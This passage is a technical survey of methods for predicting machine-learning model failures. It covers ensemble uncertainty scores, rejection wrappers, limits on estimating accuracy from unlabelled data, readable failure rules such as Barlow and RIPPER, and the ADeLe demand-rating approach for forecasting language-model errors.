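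The Risk Advisor consists of ten ensembles of gradient-boosted trees, each with 100 or 1,000 trees. The ensembles start from different random seeds, and every tree trains on a random sample of the data. For each input, ensemble m gives a probability pₘ that the primary model will fail, and p̄ is the average of the ten. Lahoti and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

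Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. They split the total uncertainty into two parts and compute a risk score:

Total uncertainty = H(p̄)

Aleatoric uncertainty = (1/10) Σ H(pₘ)

Epistemic uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/10) Σ H(pₘ)

Risk score = p̄ + H(p̄)

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more examples would not remove, such as handwriting that could be a 4 or a 9. On such inputs, the ensembles all give probabilities near 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few similar examples to learn from, which leads the ensembles to give different probabilities. The two inputs below have the same average probability but need different remedies.

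| Probabilities from the ten ensembles | p̄ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Risk score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.5 | Pass the input to a person |
| Five at 0.1, five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.5 | Collect more examples like it |

These figures describe the failure predictor's uncertainty about whether the primary model will fail. Lahoti and colleagues argue that the figures also reflect the primary model's uncertainty, because both models learned from the same data, with the same noise and gaps. They treat p̄ as a sign of a third problem, a primary model that is too simple for the task and so makes mistakes in a pattern that another model can learn.

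The split has no effect on the risk score because the two parts always add up to H(p̄), so the score depends only on the average probability. The score rises to about 1.58 when p̄ is two-thirds, then falls to 1 when failure is certain, the same as for an input with a 23% chance of failure. This drop probably matters little when the primary model is usually right and few inputs have a p̄ above two-thirds. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that a designer could weight the two parts unequally, which would make the split affect the score, but they used equal weights in their experiments.

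### What the Risk Advisor detected

Lahoti and colleagues first tried the Risk Advisor on three artificial datasets, each built to cause one kind of failure. In the first, a logistic regression had to separate two concentric circles, which no straight line can do. In the second, the training data lacked a cluster of points that appeared in the test data. In the third, noise made two crescent-shaped classes overlap. On a map of each dataset, the Risk Advisor's component for that kind of failure was highest roughly where the primary model made its mistakes.

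They then tested the risk score on 27 combinations of real data and primary models. The table compares the risk score's AUROC with that of the primary model's own confidence. The ranges cover four types of primary model: logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine.

| Data | Own confidence | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.78 | 0.80 |
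| Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST digits | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Income, from census records | 0.75–0.83 | 0.80–0.87 |
| Bar exam results | 0.70–0.76 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Wine quality: trained on white, tested on white and red | 0.57–0.72 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Heart disease: trained on US patients, tested on four countries | 0.68–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Income: trained on men, tested on men and women | 0.69–0.85 | 0.79–0.87 |
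| Bar exam: trained on white students, tested on white and Black students | 0.70–0.76 | 0.77–0.86 |

The risk score did better in 23 of the 27 combinations, tied in three and did worse in one, the random forest for heart disease. The average gain was about 0.06, but no gain on images was more than 0.02. The risk score also beat Trust Score, a method based on distances to training examples, in every combination but one.

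Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether epistemic uncertainty could pick out examples from the group missing from the training data. It did this well for red wine, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91. Two of the primary models were more confident on the unfamiliar red wines than on the white ones, so using low confidence to identify the red wines would have been worse than guessing. The AUROCs for epistemic uncertainty were lower for Black law students (0.68–0.72) and foreign heart patients (0.54–0.74), and close to chance for women in the census data (0.48–0.57).

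One possible reason is that every training record was from a man, so the trees could not split on sex and could detect women only through differences in other features. Trees also do not extrapolate, so epistemic uncertainty stops rising once an input is outside the training range.

Even so, epistemic uncertainty was useful for choosing new training data. Lahoti and colleagues retrained a logistic regression for heart disease, adding labelled patients with the highest epistemic uncertainty first. After they added 20% of the available examples, accuracy on patients from outside the original population rose from 60% to 90%. With the other ways of choosing patients, accuracy was still around 70% after they added 40%. The gains were smaller on the census and law school data.

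### Wrappers that reject doubtful answers

A wrapper is a program that releases some of a classifier's answers and withholds others. It can use a risk score like the one above, or combine several measures of uncertainty into a yes-or-no decision. Because it treats the classifier as a black box, engineers can add it to a system without retraining or changing the classifier.

Lahoti and colleagues simulated a wrapper that sent the riskiest inputs to an expert who was always right. They measured the result with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the wrapper picks inputs at random and 1 if it sends every misclassified input before any correctly classified one. For the neural network that classified wine, the ratio was 0.14 when the wrapper ranked inputs by the network's own confidence and 0.50 when it used the risk score. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were 0.57 and 0.59. Real experts also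 make mistakes, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice.

Most wrappers need a cut-off, and a cut-off chosen under one set of conditions may not suit another. Suppose an operator sets the cut-off to reject 10% of ordinary inputs. If a fault raises every score, the wrapper may reject most inputs, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. A fault that lowers accuracy without affecting the scores is more dangerous, because the wrapper will still reject only 10% of inputs and will let through many more wrong answers.

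A wrapper can also accept or reject a whole dataset. The operator chooses the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, say five percentage points, and compares the average predicted chance of a correct answer on the test data with the average on the new data. A non-inferiority test then accepts the new data only if it can rule out a larger drop at a chosen confidence level.

For instance, the averages might be 90% on 1,000 test inputs and 88% on 1,000 new ones, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each set. The upper limit on the drop is then about 3.5 points at 95% confidence, so the new data pass. But the test allows only for chance errors, so if the predictions for the new data are ten points too optimistic, the true drop is 12 points and the data still pass.

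### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Could a better failure predictor remove this kind of error by studying the new data more closely? Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that it could not without further assumptions. They considered an operator who has labelled data from the old conditions and only unlabelled inputs from the new ones. The accuracy under the new conditions is:

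accuracy = Σₓ q(x) · q(f(x) | x)

Here q(x) is the share of new inputs with features x, f(x) is the primary model's answer for them, and q(f(x) | x) is the chance that this answer is right. Unlabelled data give q(x) and f(x), but not q(f(x) | x). Unless an assumption determines that chance, accuracy is not identifiable, meaning different values fit the available data equally well, however much unlabelled data is collected.

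Those values can be far apart. Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. At first, half of the patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 30% of the others have a fever. The classifier is right 80% of the time, and 60% of patients have a fever. Later, the share with a fever rises to 78%, which has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Patients with flu | Accuracy |
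|---|---|---|
| Flu has spread, and its symptoms are the same | 80% | 86% |
| More patients have a fever, and a fever indicates flu as often as before | 61% | 78% |
| Another illness is causing fevers in patients without flu | 50% | 62% |

A predictor whose only input is who has a fever must give the same forecast in all three cases, so it will be wrong by at least 12 percentage points in one of them.

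Statisticians call the first case label shift, because the mix of correct answers changes while each class looks the same. The second is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the correct answers does not. Either assumption makes accuracy identifiable in this example, but the two give different values for it.

The user's choice of corruptions is also such an assumption, although Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann write that their method needs no explicit assumptions about how the data's distribution changes. The forest learns how accuracy relates to the pattern of outputs under the chosen corruptions, and its forecasts are right only if the same relationship holds in the new data. In the flu example, a forest trained on simulations of the other illness would learn that more fevers mean lower accuracy, so it would forecast a drop in a flu epidemic even though accuracy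 had risen.

The method's success with unlisted errors does not contradict the proof. Many data errors probably affect a classifier's outputs in similar ways, so a forest trained on some of them can often recognise the effects of others. But an operator cannot tell from unlabelled data alone whether a new error is one the forest can recognise.

Later methods do not require a list of errors, but they still rely on assumptions. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024) presents PAPE, a method that outperformed its rivals on more than 900 combinations of census data and classifiers. PAPE assumes covariate shift, which rules out the first and third explanations in the flu example, although the paper describes the method as free of assumptions about the nature of the shift. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs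 above it equals the primary model's accuracy on those inputs. It then uses the share of new inputs above that threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy, which assumes that confidence and correctness are still related in the same way.

Ranking datasets by accuracy is easier than estimating the accuracy on each, because an error shared by all the estimates does not change their order. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used large language models to predict a classifier's errors in 15 domains and ranked the domains accordingly. These rankings matched the true ones better than rankings from methods that measure how much the data have changed. They were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones.

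An operator needs some correct answers to check that match, but a small number may be enough. In the flu example, testing 100 randomly chosen patients would usually distinguish an accuracy of 86% from one of 62%, without any assumption about why fevers had become more common.

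## Decision trees and rules that describe where a model fails

An engineer who wants to repair the primary model needs to know what its failures have in common. An ensemble of hundreds of trees can score an input's risk of failure, but it is too complex for a person to read for those patterns. A single shallow tree or a short list of rules can describe the common ones, though it will miss failures that fit no simple description.

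### How Barlow builds its trees

A decision tree is readable only if its features mean something to people, so the pixels of a photograph won't do. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, took the features from a second image classifier instead of paying people to label each picture. Their method, Barlow, uses the 2,048 numbers in the second-to-last layer of a "robust" network, which is trained on images altered, within a fixed limit, to increase its error as much as possible. These features tend to correspond to things people recognise, such as a dog's collar. Later predictors for language models use other readable features, such as ratings of a task's demands or sparse features of the model's activations.

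Barlow examines one class at a time. Among images labelled "purse", it looks for a pattern in the purses that the primary model misses. Among images that the primary model calls purses, it looks for a pattern in the false ones. For each feature F in the group, it computes the mutual information with E, which records whether the primary model failed:

I(F; E) = H(E) − H(E | F)

H is entropy, so the result measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about failure. Barlow keeps the 20 features that reduce it most and trains a tree on them, at most three questions deep, to separate failures from successes.

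The engineer works out what a feature represents by looking at the images in which it is strongest. Heatmaps mark the region of each image that activates the feature, and altered copies of the images exaggerate what the feature responds to. In one case, the images all contained sky, water and ground, and the heatmaps marked the ground.

### Error rate against error coverage

Singla and colleagues describe each branch of a tree with two numbers:

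error rate = failures in the branch / images in the branch

error coverage = failures in the branch / failures in the whole group

One of their trees concerns images labelled "purse" and asks a single question, whether feature 1456 is below 0.3641. The feature responds to buckles, so the branch below the cut-off holds mostly purses with no visible buckle. The published percentages, applied to 1,300 purse images, give these counts:

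| | Images | Failures | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Buckle feature high | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.8% | 100% |

The primary model fails about twice as often when the buckle feature is low. An engineer could mask buckles in the training images so that the model has to learn the rest of the purse.

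This tree is a weak failure predictor, however. If it raised an alarm for every purse in the first row, 58% of the alarms would be false, and its AUROC would be 0.62. A conventional tree would never raise an alarm, because the model classifies most images in both branches correctly. Singla and colleagues write that their rules are meant to guide engineers rather than predict failure. They therefore rank branches by error rate × error coverage, so a branch with a raised error rate can score well even if that rate is below 50%.

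The two measures are linked:

error coverage = share of images in the branch × (error rate of the branch / base rate)

A branch with twice the base rate of failure and a tenth of the images therefore contains only a fifth of the failures. The table shows how the failure rate in a branch and the share of failures it covers vary across four more single-question trees for the same primary model.

| Class and pattern | Base rate | Error rate | Error coverage | Share of images |
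|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat, no close-up of the face | 50% | 88% | 45% | 25% |
| Monastery, no greenery | 39% | 63% | 35% | 22% |
| Hog, not pinkish | 33% | 68% | 78% | 38% |
| Baseball, no visible stitching | 11% | 30% | 97% | 34% |

When the tiger cat rule predicts a failure, it is right about seven times in eight, but it misses more than half of the failures. The baseball rule catches nearly all of them, but seven in ten of its alarms are false. Both rules could be useful to an engineer, but only the tiger cat rule would be much use for withholding answers.

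Adding questions to a tree does not always help. Singla and colleagues measured the share of classes whose highest-ranked branch had an error rate more than ten points above the base rate and covered more than 20% of the failures. When they grouped images by label, this share rose from 60% with one question to 90% with three. When the robust network was the primary model, the share fell from 98% to 90%, probably because deeper trees spread the failures over more branches.

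Singla and colleagues calculated all these figures on the same images they used to build the tree. The images came from ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 examples per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. The primary model was also trained on these images, so its failures on new photographs may follow different patterns.

### Whether people can use the descriptions

Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 feature visualisations to 312 crowd workers, and about five workers described each one. On average, workers found more than 800 of the features easy to describe and were confident in their descriptions. But confident workers did not always agree. For one feature that workers rated easy, found in images of scuba divers, the five short descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "square face".

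In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined trees for two groups of images. All of them could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. Some noticed features that the primary model should not have relied on, such as one for seat belts that seemed to detect hair. To fix the failures, participants most often proposed collecting more data. The study recorded only their opinions and plans, so it does not show whether the fixes would have worked or whether the participants could predict new failures.

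*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to predict a language model's failures. Twenty people decided whether they would rely on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied written descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted its failures better the second time. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

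The results also varied by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. A person has to judge whether a readable rule applies, which adds a source of error that an automatic predictor avoids.

Stringham and colleagues also measured what share of a model's errors such rules could cover. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill required and kept the skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. After they set aside one skill with 0% accuracy, only one skill qualified for GPT-4o, the stronger model, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. Someone who learned that rule would have no warning of the other 89%. Five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors.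 In a second benchmark, every mathematics subject qualified for GPT-3.5, so the subjects together covered all its errors, but a rule against using the model for any mathematics does not separate its failures from its successes.

### Learning rules when each test is expensive

Rules of this kind can also describe failures of systems that are not machine learning models. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) studied a network router and cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. One test of the router took about four and a half minutes and one test of an aircraft autopilot about half a minute, so running thousands of tests would have taken too long.

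They therefore let a surrogate model, a cheap imitation of the system, supply many of the labels. Each real test produces a score, which is negative for a failure and otherwise counts as a pass. Half of the time budget goes on real tests. The surrogate learns to predict scores from 80% of the results, and its average error e on the remaining 20% serves as a safety margin. For each new test input, the program then checks whether the predicted score is clear of zero by more than e:

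| Predicted score | Error e | Range | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 to 10 | Label as a pass without running the test |
| −1 | 2 | −3 to 1 | Run the test, then retrain the surrogate |

Jodat and colleagues trained seven types of surrogate, including a random forest and a small neural network, and used whichever had the lowest error at the time. Because e is an average error, some predictions miss by more than the margin and produce wrong labels. On 12 requirements that were quick to test, about 1.4% of the labels were wrong.

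A program called RIPPER then extracts IF–THEN rules from the labelled tests. It builds one rule at a time, adding conditions until the rule excludes nearly all the passing tests, then pruning conditions that do not help. It removes the tests that the rule covers and starts the next. Jodat and colleagues preferred RIPPER to a decision tree, which may have to repeat the same conditions in several branches. In their comparison, the trees produced 40% more rules.

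Averaged over 16 requirements, the resulting rules predicted passes and failures with 83% accuracy. They caught 88% of the failures, and 72% of their failure predictions were right. Fifteen of the requirements came from simulation models published by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin, and one was for the router. The test inputs were drawn at random from each system's usual input ranges, so the figures measure how well the rules work on new inputs within those ranges. Rules learned from random tests without a surrogate caught 83% of the failures, but only 57% of their failure predictions were right.

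### Failures that are not the system's fault

Jodat and colleagues were looking for spurious failures, which happen because the input is invalid or unrealistic. One requirement was that the autopilot should bring the aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The program found this rule:

IF pitch wheel ≤ −28 and throttle ≤ 0.1 for the first 300 seconds, THEN fail

The aircraft cannot climb with its nose down and almost no power, however good the autopilot is. A tester can use the rule to skip such inputs, and a designer can use it to add a safeguard against pilot error.

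To find candidates for spurious failures, Jodat and colleagues kept only the failure rules that had no exceptions in the data they were learned from. An experienced network engineer confirmed all seven rules for the router. The engineer learned from one of them that call quality became unacceptable when the combined traffic in three priority classes exceeded 75% of their combined maximum. RIPPER could find this limit only because the researchers had supplied sums of traffic as features. For the autopilot, the aircraft's handbook confirmed 47 of 56 rules, and the other nine may point to real faults.

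The 83% accuracy measures how well the full rule sets, not just these selected rules, predict passes and failures of every kind. Some of that accuracy probably comes from predicting failures on inputs that no system could handle, which reveals little about the system's own weaknesses.

### Leaving doubtful cases undecided

A rule set does not have to cover every input. In *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025), some rules predict a pass and others a failure, and the tester runs any test that no rule covers. The tester also sets the minimum confidence a rule must have. For the router, a minimum of 60–70% left about 20% of tests undecided, and 78% of the decisions were right. Raising the minimum to 80% added less than five points of accuracy but left another 25% of tests undecided. For one requirement of a simulated self-driving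 system, with a minimum of 90% or more, the rules decided only 24% of tests, all correctly.

The way a program searches for rules also affects this balance. The best method overall was genetic programming, which starts with random conditions and repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful ones. It scored them with the Ochiai formula, which engineers use to locate faulty lines of code. For a rule that predicts failure, the formula reduces to:

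Ochiai score = √(error rate × error coverage)

It therefore ranks such rules in the same order as Barlow's measure. In the experiments on simulators that sometimes gave different results for the same input, genetic programming decided an average of 60% of tests correctly, compared with 22% for decision trees and 11% for a conventional rule learner, counting undecided tests against each method. But when the rule learner reached a decision, it was right more often at most confidence levels. Its rules had to satisfy more conditions, so they applied to fewer tests.

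A revised version, *Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025), uses the rules to filter out tests not worth running. On average, 88.7% of the rules matched or overlapped with known invalid inputs, operating limits or safe conditions. Filtering is a more modest use than replacing test results, and rules with low coverage suit it well because each test they remove saves time and the rest still run.

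### Predicting the type of a failure

Some predictors are meant to identify the cause of an error. In *Why is the prediction wrong?*, Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree to diagnose whether a classifier got a case wrong because the classifier was too weak or because the classes overlapped. The tree's diagnoses were right more than 80% of the time, and it also worked on classifiers and datasets it had not been trained on.

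In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) predicted the types of errors that models make when answering questions about photographs. They gave three such models about 17,000 questions, three times each, and counted a failure when a model got a question wrong all three times. GPT-5 then sorted the failures into 12 types, such as miscounting, misreading text and confusing left with right. A small classifier learned to predict the type without seeing the primary model's answer.

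The classifier's first choice was the correct type for 50–66% of failures, and the correct type was among its top two choices for 73–78%. Part of this success comes from common types, since accuracy falls to 31–48% when every type counts equally. That is still well above the 8% expected from guessing among 12 types. Although the classifier's output is readable, it is hard to see how the classifier reaches it, because it uses 2,560 internal numbers from another vision-language model and 22 measures of that model's uncertainty.

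Naming the type of a known failure is a different task from forecasting a failure:

P(failure of type k) = P(failure) × P(type k, given a failure)

The type figures measure only the last term. If a model gives a wrong answer to "How many birds are on the wire?", the question alone suggests that it miscounted, but the model may answer nearly all such questions correctly. When two of Hou and colleagues' models failed on the same question, they made the same type of error 71–76% of the time. Yet both failed on only about a third of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The type of error seems to depend mostly on the question, while whether a model fails seems to depend more on the model.

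A classifier with the same inputs predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.79–0.81, but with a separate predictor for each model, only 25–41% of its alarms were correct. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, 41% of alarms were correct, and the top two predicted failure types included the correct one for 73% of failures. If the type predictions are as accurate for flagged failures as for failures overall, about 30% of alarms that name two possible types would correctly predict a failure and include its type.

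Telling the primary models the correct error type did not reliably improve their answers. Hou and colleagues told each model the type of error it had made on each question it had failed, and asked it to reason step by step on the others. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and barely changed for GPT-5 Nano, but fell from 78.3% to 76.2% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Hints from a small model trained to write them for each image and question raised accuracy by four to eight points for all three.

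## Predicting language model failures from nineteen task ratings

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) uses features that people defined in advance, whereas Barlow takes its features from a neural network and an engineer has to work out afterwards what they mean. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) described each of 16,108 test questions by 19 numbers, most of them ratings of how much the question demands of whoever answers it. They trained a random forest to predict from those numbers whether a language model would answer correctly. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

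### The scales

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover knowledge. Two more, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above". The table lists all 18, with the ratings for a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Scale | What the question demands | Rating |
|---|---|---|
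| Attention and scan | Finding particular details in the material | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, reasoning by analogy | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what does not | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring one's own reasoning | 2 |
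| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe or want | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to reach conclusions | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Picturing objects and how they interact | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 |
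| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic, computing | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology | 4 |
| Social sciences | Knowledge of history, psychology, the arts | 0 |
| Atypicality | Coping with an unusual question | 3 |
| Volume | Time a competent person would need | 2 |

The nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for a good open-ended one. According to the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a program computes it from the number of options, so nobody has to rate it.

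A level is meant to represent the same difficulty on every scale. A question is at level 3 if a random group of 10³ people would have a 95% chance of including someone who could answer it, which means about three people in a thousand could. At level 4 the group is 10⁴ people, and so on. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

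These levels are a rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to calibrate them using questions with known human success rates, with a language model helping to adjust those rates to the world population. The exact spacing of the levels matters little to a random forest, because its trees use only their order.

### How GPT-4o assigns the ratings

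GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned all the ratings. The prompt for each scale contained the question and a rubric describing the six levels, with three example questions per level. It also included instructions to reason step by step and end with a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating a question on every scale therefore took 18 requests, and rating the whole set took 289,944.

One of the simpler questions is how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long will be when enlarged to a width of 10 cm. GPT-4o rated the question level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences and no higher on any other scale. The question has ten answer options, so its unguessability is 90.

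To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus and settled small ones by majority vote. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86, compared with 0.83 among the researchers themselves before the discussion.

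GPT-4o still made some large errors. For example, it rated the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences. The researchers rated it a 0, probably because biology belongs under natural sciences.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether the ratings depended on the order of the answer options, which should not matter. They shuffled the options in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. The new ratings agreed closely with the old ones on most scales. Agreement averaged 0.92 but was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

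### The questions and the primary models

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, including law school entrance exams, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions. They removed those that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or supplied with a wrong answer, and those on which two grading models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagreed about whether an answer was right. About 73% of the questions remained. This cleaning reduced noise in the record of failures, but it probably makes the results look better than they would be in ordinary use, where people ask many badly worded questions.

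The 15 primary models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that often repeated the question instead of answering it, to 84% for OpenAI's o1. Six (o1, o1-mini and four small DeepSeek models) were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each primary model, using only that model's results. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest given the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Averaging discards the word order. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict whether the primary model would succeed.

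### Results on new tasks and benchmarks

In the easiest test, the training and test data contained different questions from the same tasks. The second test held out whole tasks, and the third held out whole benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error (ECE), both averaged over the 15 primary models.

| What is new in the test | 19 ratings | Fine-tuned LLaMA | Word embeddings |
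|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.805 / 0.032 |
| Tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.740 / 0.047 |
| Benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.692 / 0.121 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The *Nature* version gives almost the same AUROCs for the 19 ratings: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747.

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned LLaMA had a slightly higher AUROC than the ratings for ten of the 15 primary models. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better for all 15. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a predictor that reads the text can learn which wording is typical of a hard benchmark, and this doesn't help when the benchmark changes. A rating of 4 for logical reasoning, however, is meant to indicate the same demand on every benchmark.

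The word embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. The test's design may explain this. Suppose a primary model gets 90% of one benchmark right and 50% of another, and the predictor has learned only the average success rate in its training data. If each benchmark is held out in turn, the predictor forecasts 50% for the easy one and 90% for the hard one. If the results are pooled, the AUROC falls below 0.5 because the hard questions have the higher forecasts. The same effect may have lowered the other two predictors' scores.

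Training a forest on a laptop processor took about 4 seconds with the ratings and 160 seconds with word embeddings. The 4 seconds do not include the time GPT-4o took to produce the ratings. Fine-tuning LLaMA took about 300 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for each primary model.

The averages give more weight to the more accurate primary models because, Zhou and colleagues say, these better represent current and future systems. Forecasts were generally better for these models, so the weighting raises the figures for the ratings, but it hardly affects the comparison. The unweighted averages for new benchmarks are 0.742 for the ratings, 0.683 for the fine-tuned LLaMA and 0.522 for the word embeddings.

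Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the method has about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the method's AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.882, rather than an accuracy on new ones. The AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. All three AUROCs pool easy and hard benchmarks, and prediction within a single benchmark is usually harder.

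The comparison leaves out the primary models' own confidence, which did slightly better than a random forest in the GPT-3 study. Zhou and colleagues object that measuring confidence often requires access to a model's internals or several runs, and that it does not help explain why the model fails. These are reasons to want an alternative, but they do not show which method predicts failures better.

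### How many ratings the forest needs

The supplement includes tests with fewer features. The table gives the AUROC for each set, using the *Nature* figures.

| Features | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11, after merging related scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The 6 most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
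| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The 11 features come from merging related scales, such as the five kinds of knowledge, and keeping the highest rating in each group. The six most important features were calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

Cutting the features from 19 to six lowered the AUROC by 0.027 on familiar tasks but by only 0.005 on new benchmarks. The other 13 features may help partly by identifying which benchmark a question came from, which is useful only if the forest has already seen that benchmark. The comparison slightly favours the six because Zhou and colleagues chose them using forests trained on all the benchmarks, including those later held out. On new benchmarks, the calibration error was also higher with six features (0.056)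 than with all 19 (0.038).

For the last row of the table, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, a forest given only this rating did about as well as the fine-tuned LLaMA (0.699 against 0.692). A general sense of how hard each question is therefore seems to account for much of what can be predicted about failures on a new benchmark. The detailed ratings add about 0.05 to the forest's score.

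Predictions based only on atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, even though these three ratings don't measure any ability or field of knowledge. Zhou and colleagues see this as a flaw in the benchmarks. A test of reasoning should not be hard mainly because its questions are long, unfamiliar or hard to guess.

### Prediction without a trained forest

Because the features are demands, a simple formula can replace the forest by comparing each demand with the primary model's ability on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues define ability as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is rated higher. For example, LLaMA-3.1-405B, the largest of the Meta models, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences.

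For each scale, the formula converts the gap between ability a and demand d into a probability, σ(a − d), with the same function that logistic regression uses. The medical question has a demand of 4 for natural sciences, so for LLaMA-3.1-405B the probability on that scale is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. The formula then combines the 18 probabilities with g, the chance of guessing the answer:

S = [(σ(a₁ − d₁)^r + … + σ(a₁₈ − d₁₈)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

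With r = 1 this is an ordinary average, so strength on one scale makes up for weakness on another. Smaller values of r give more weight to the lowest probabilities. The ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, but with r = 0.25 the result is 0.35. A smaller r suits questions where one missing skill is enough to cause failure.

The best of the three values tested was r = 0.25, with an average AUROC of 0.757. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.106. The forest did much better on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration error of 0.011, but the formula lets a user see which scale caused a low forecast.

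Logistic regression on the 19 features came closer to the forest, with AUROCs of 0.801 on familiar tasks, 0.781 on new tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, it nearly matched the forest for the nine primary models that were not reasoning models, averaging 0.76 against 0.77, but for the six reasoning models it averaged only 0.65 against the forest's 0.70. Reasoning models' failures may depend more on combinations of demands, which a linear classifier cannot express.

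### The large model behind the small forest

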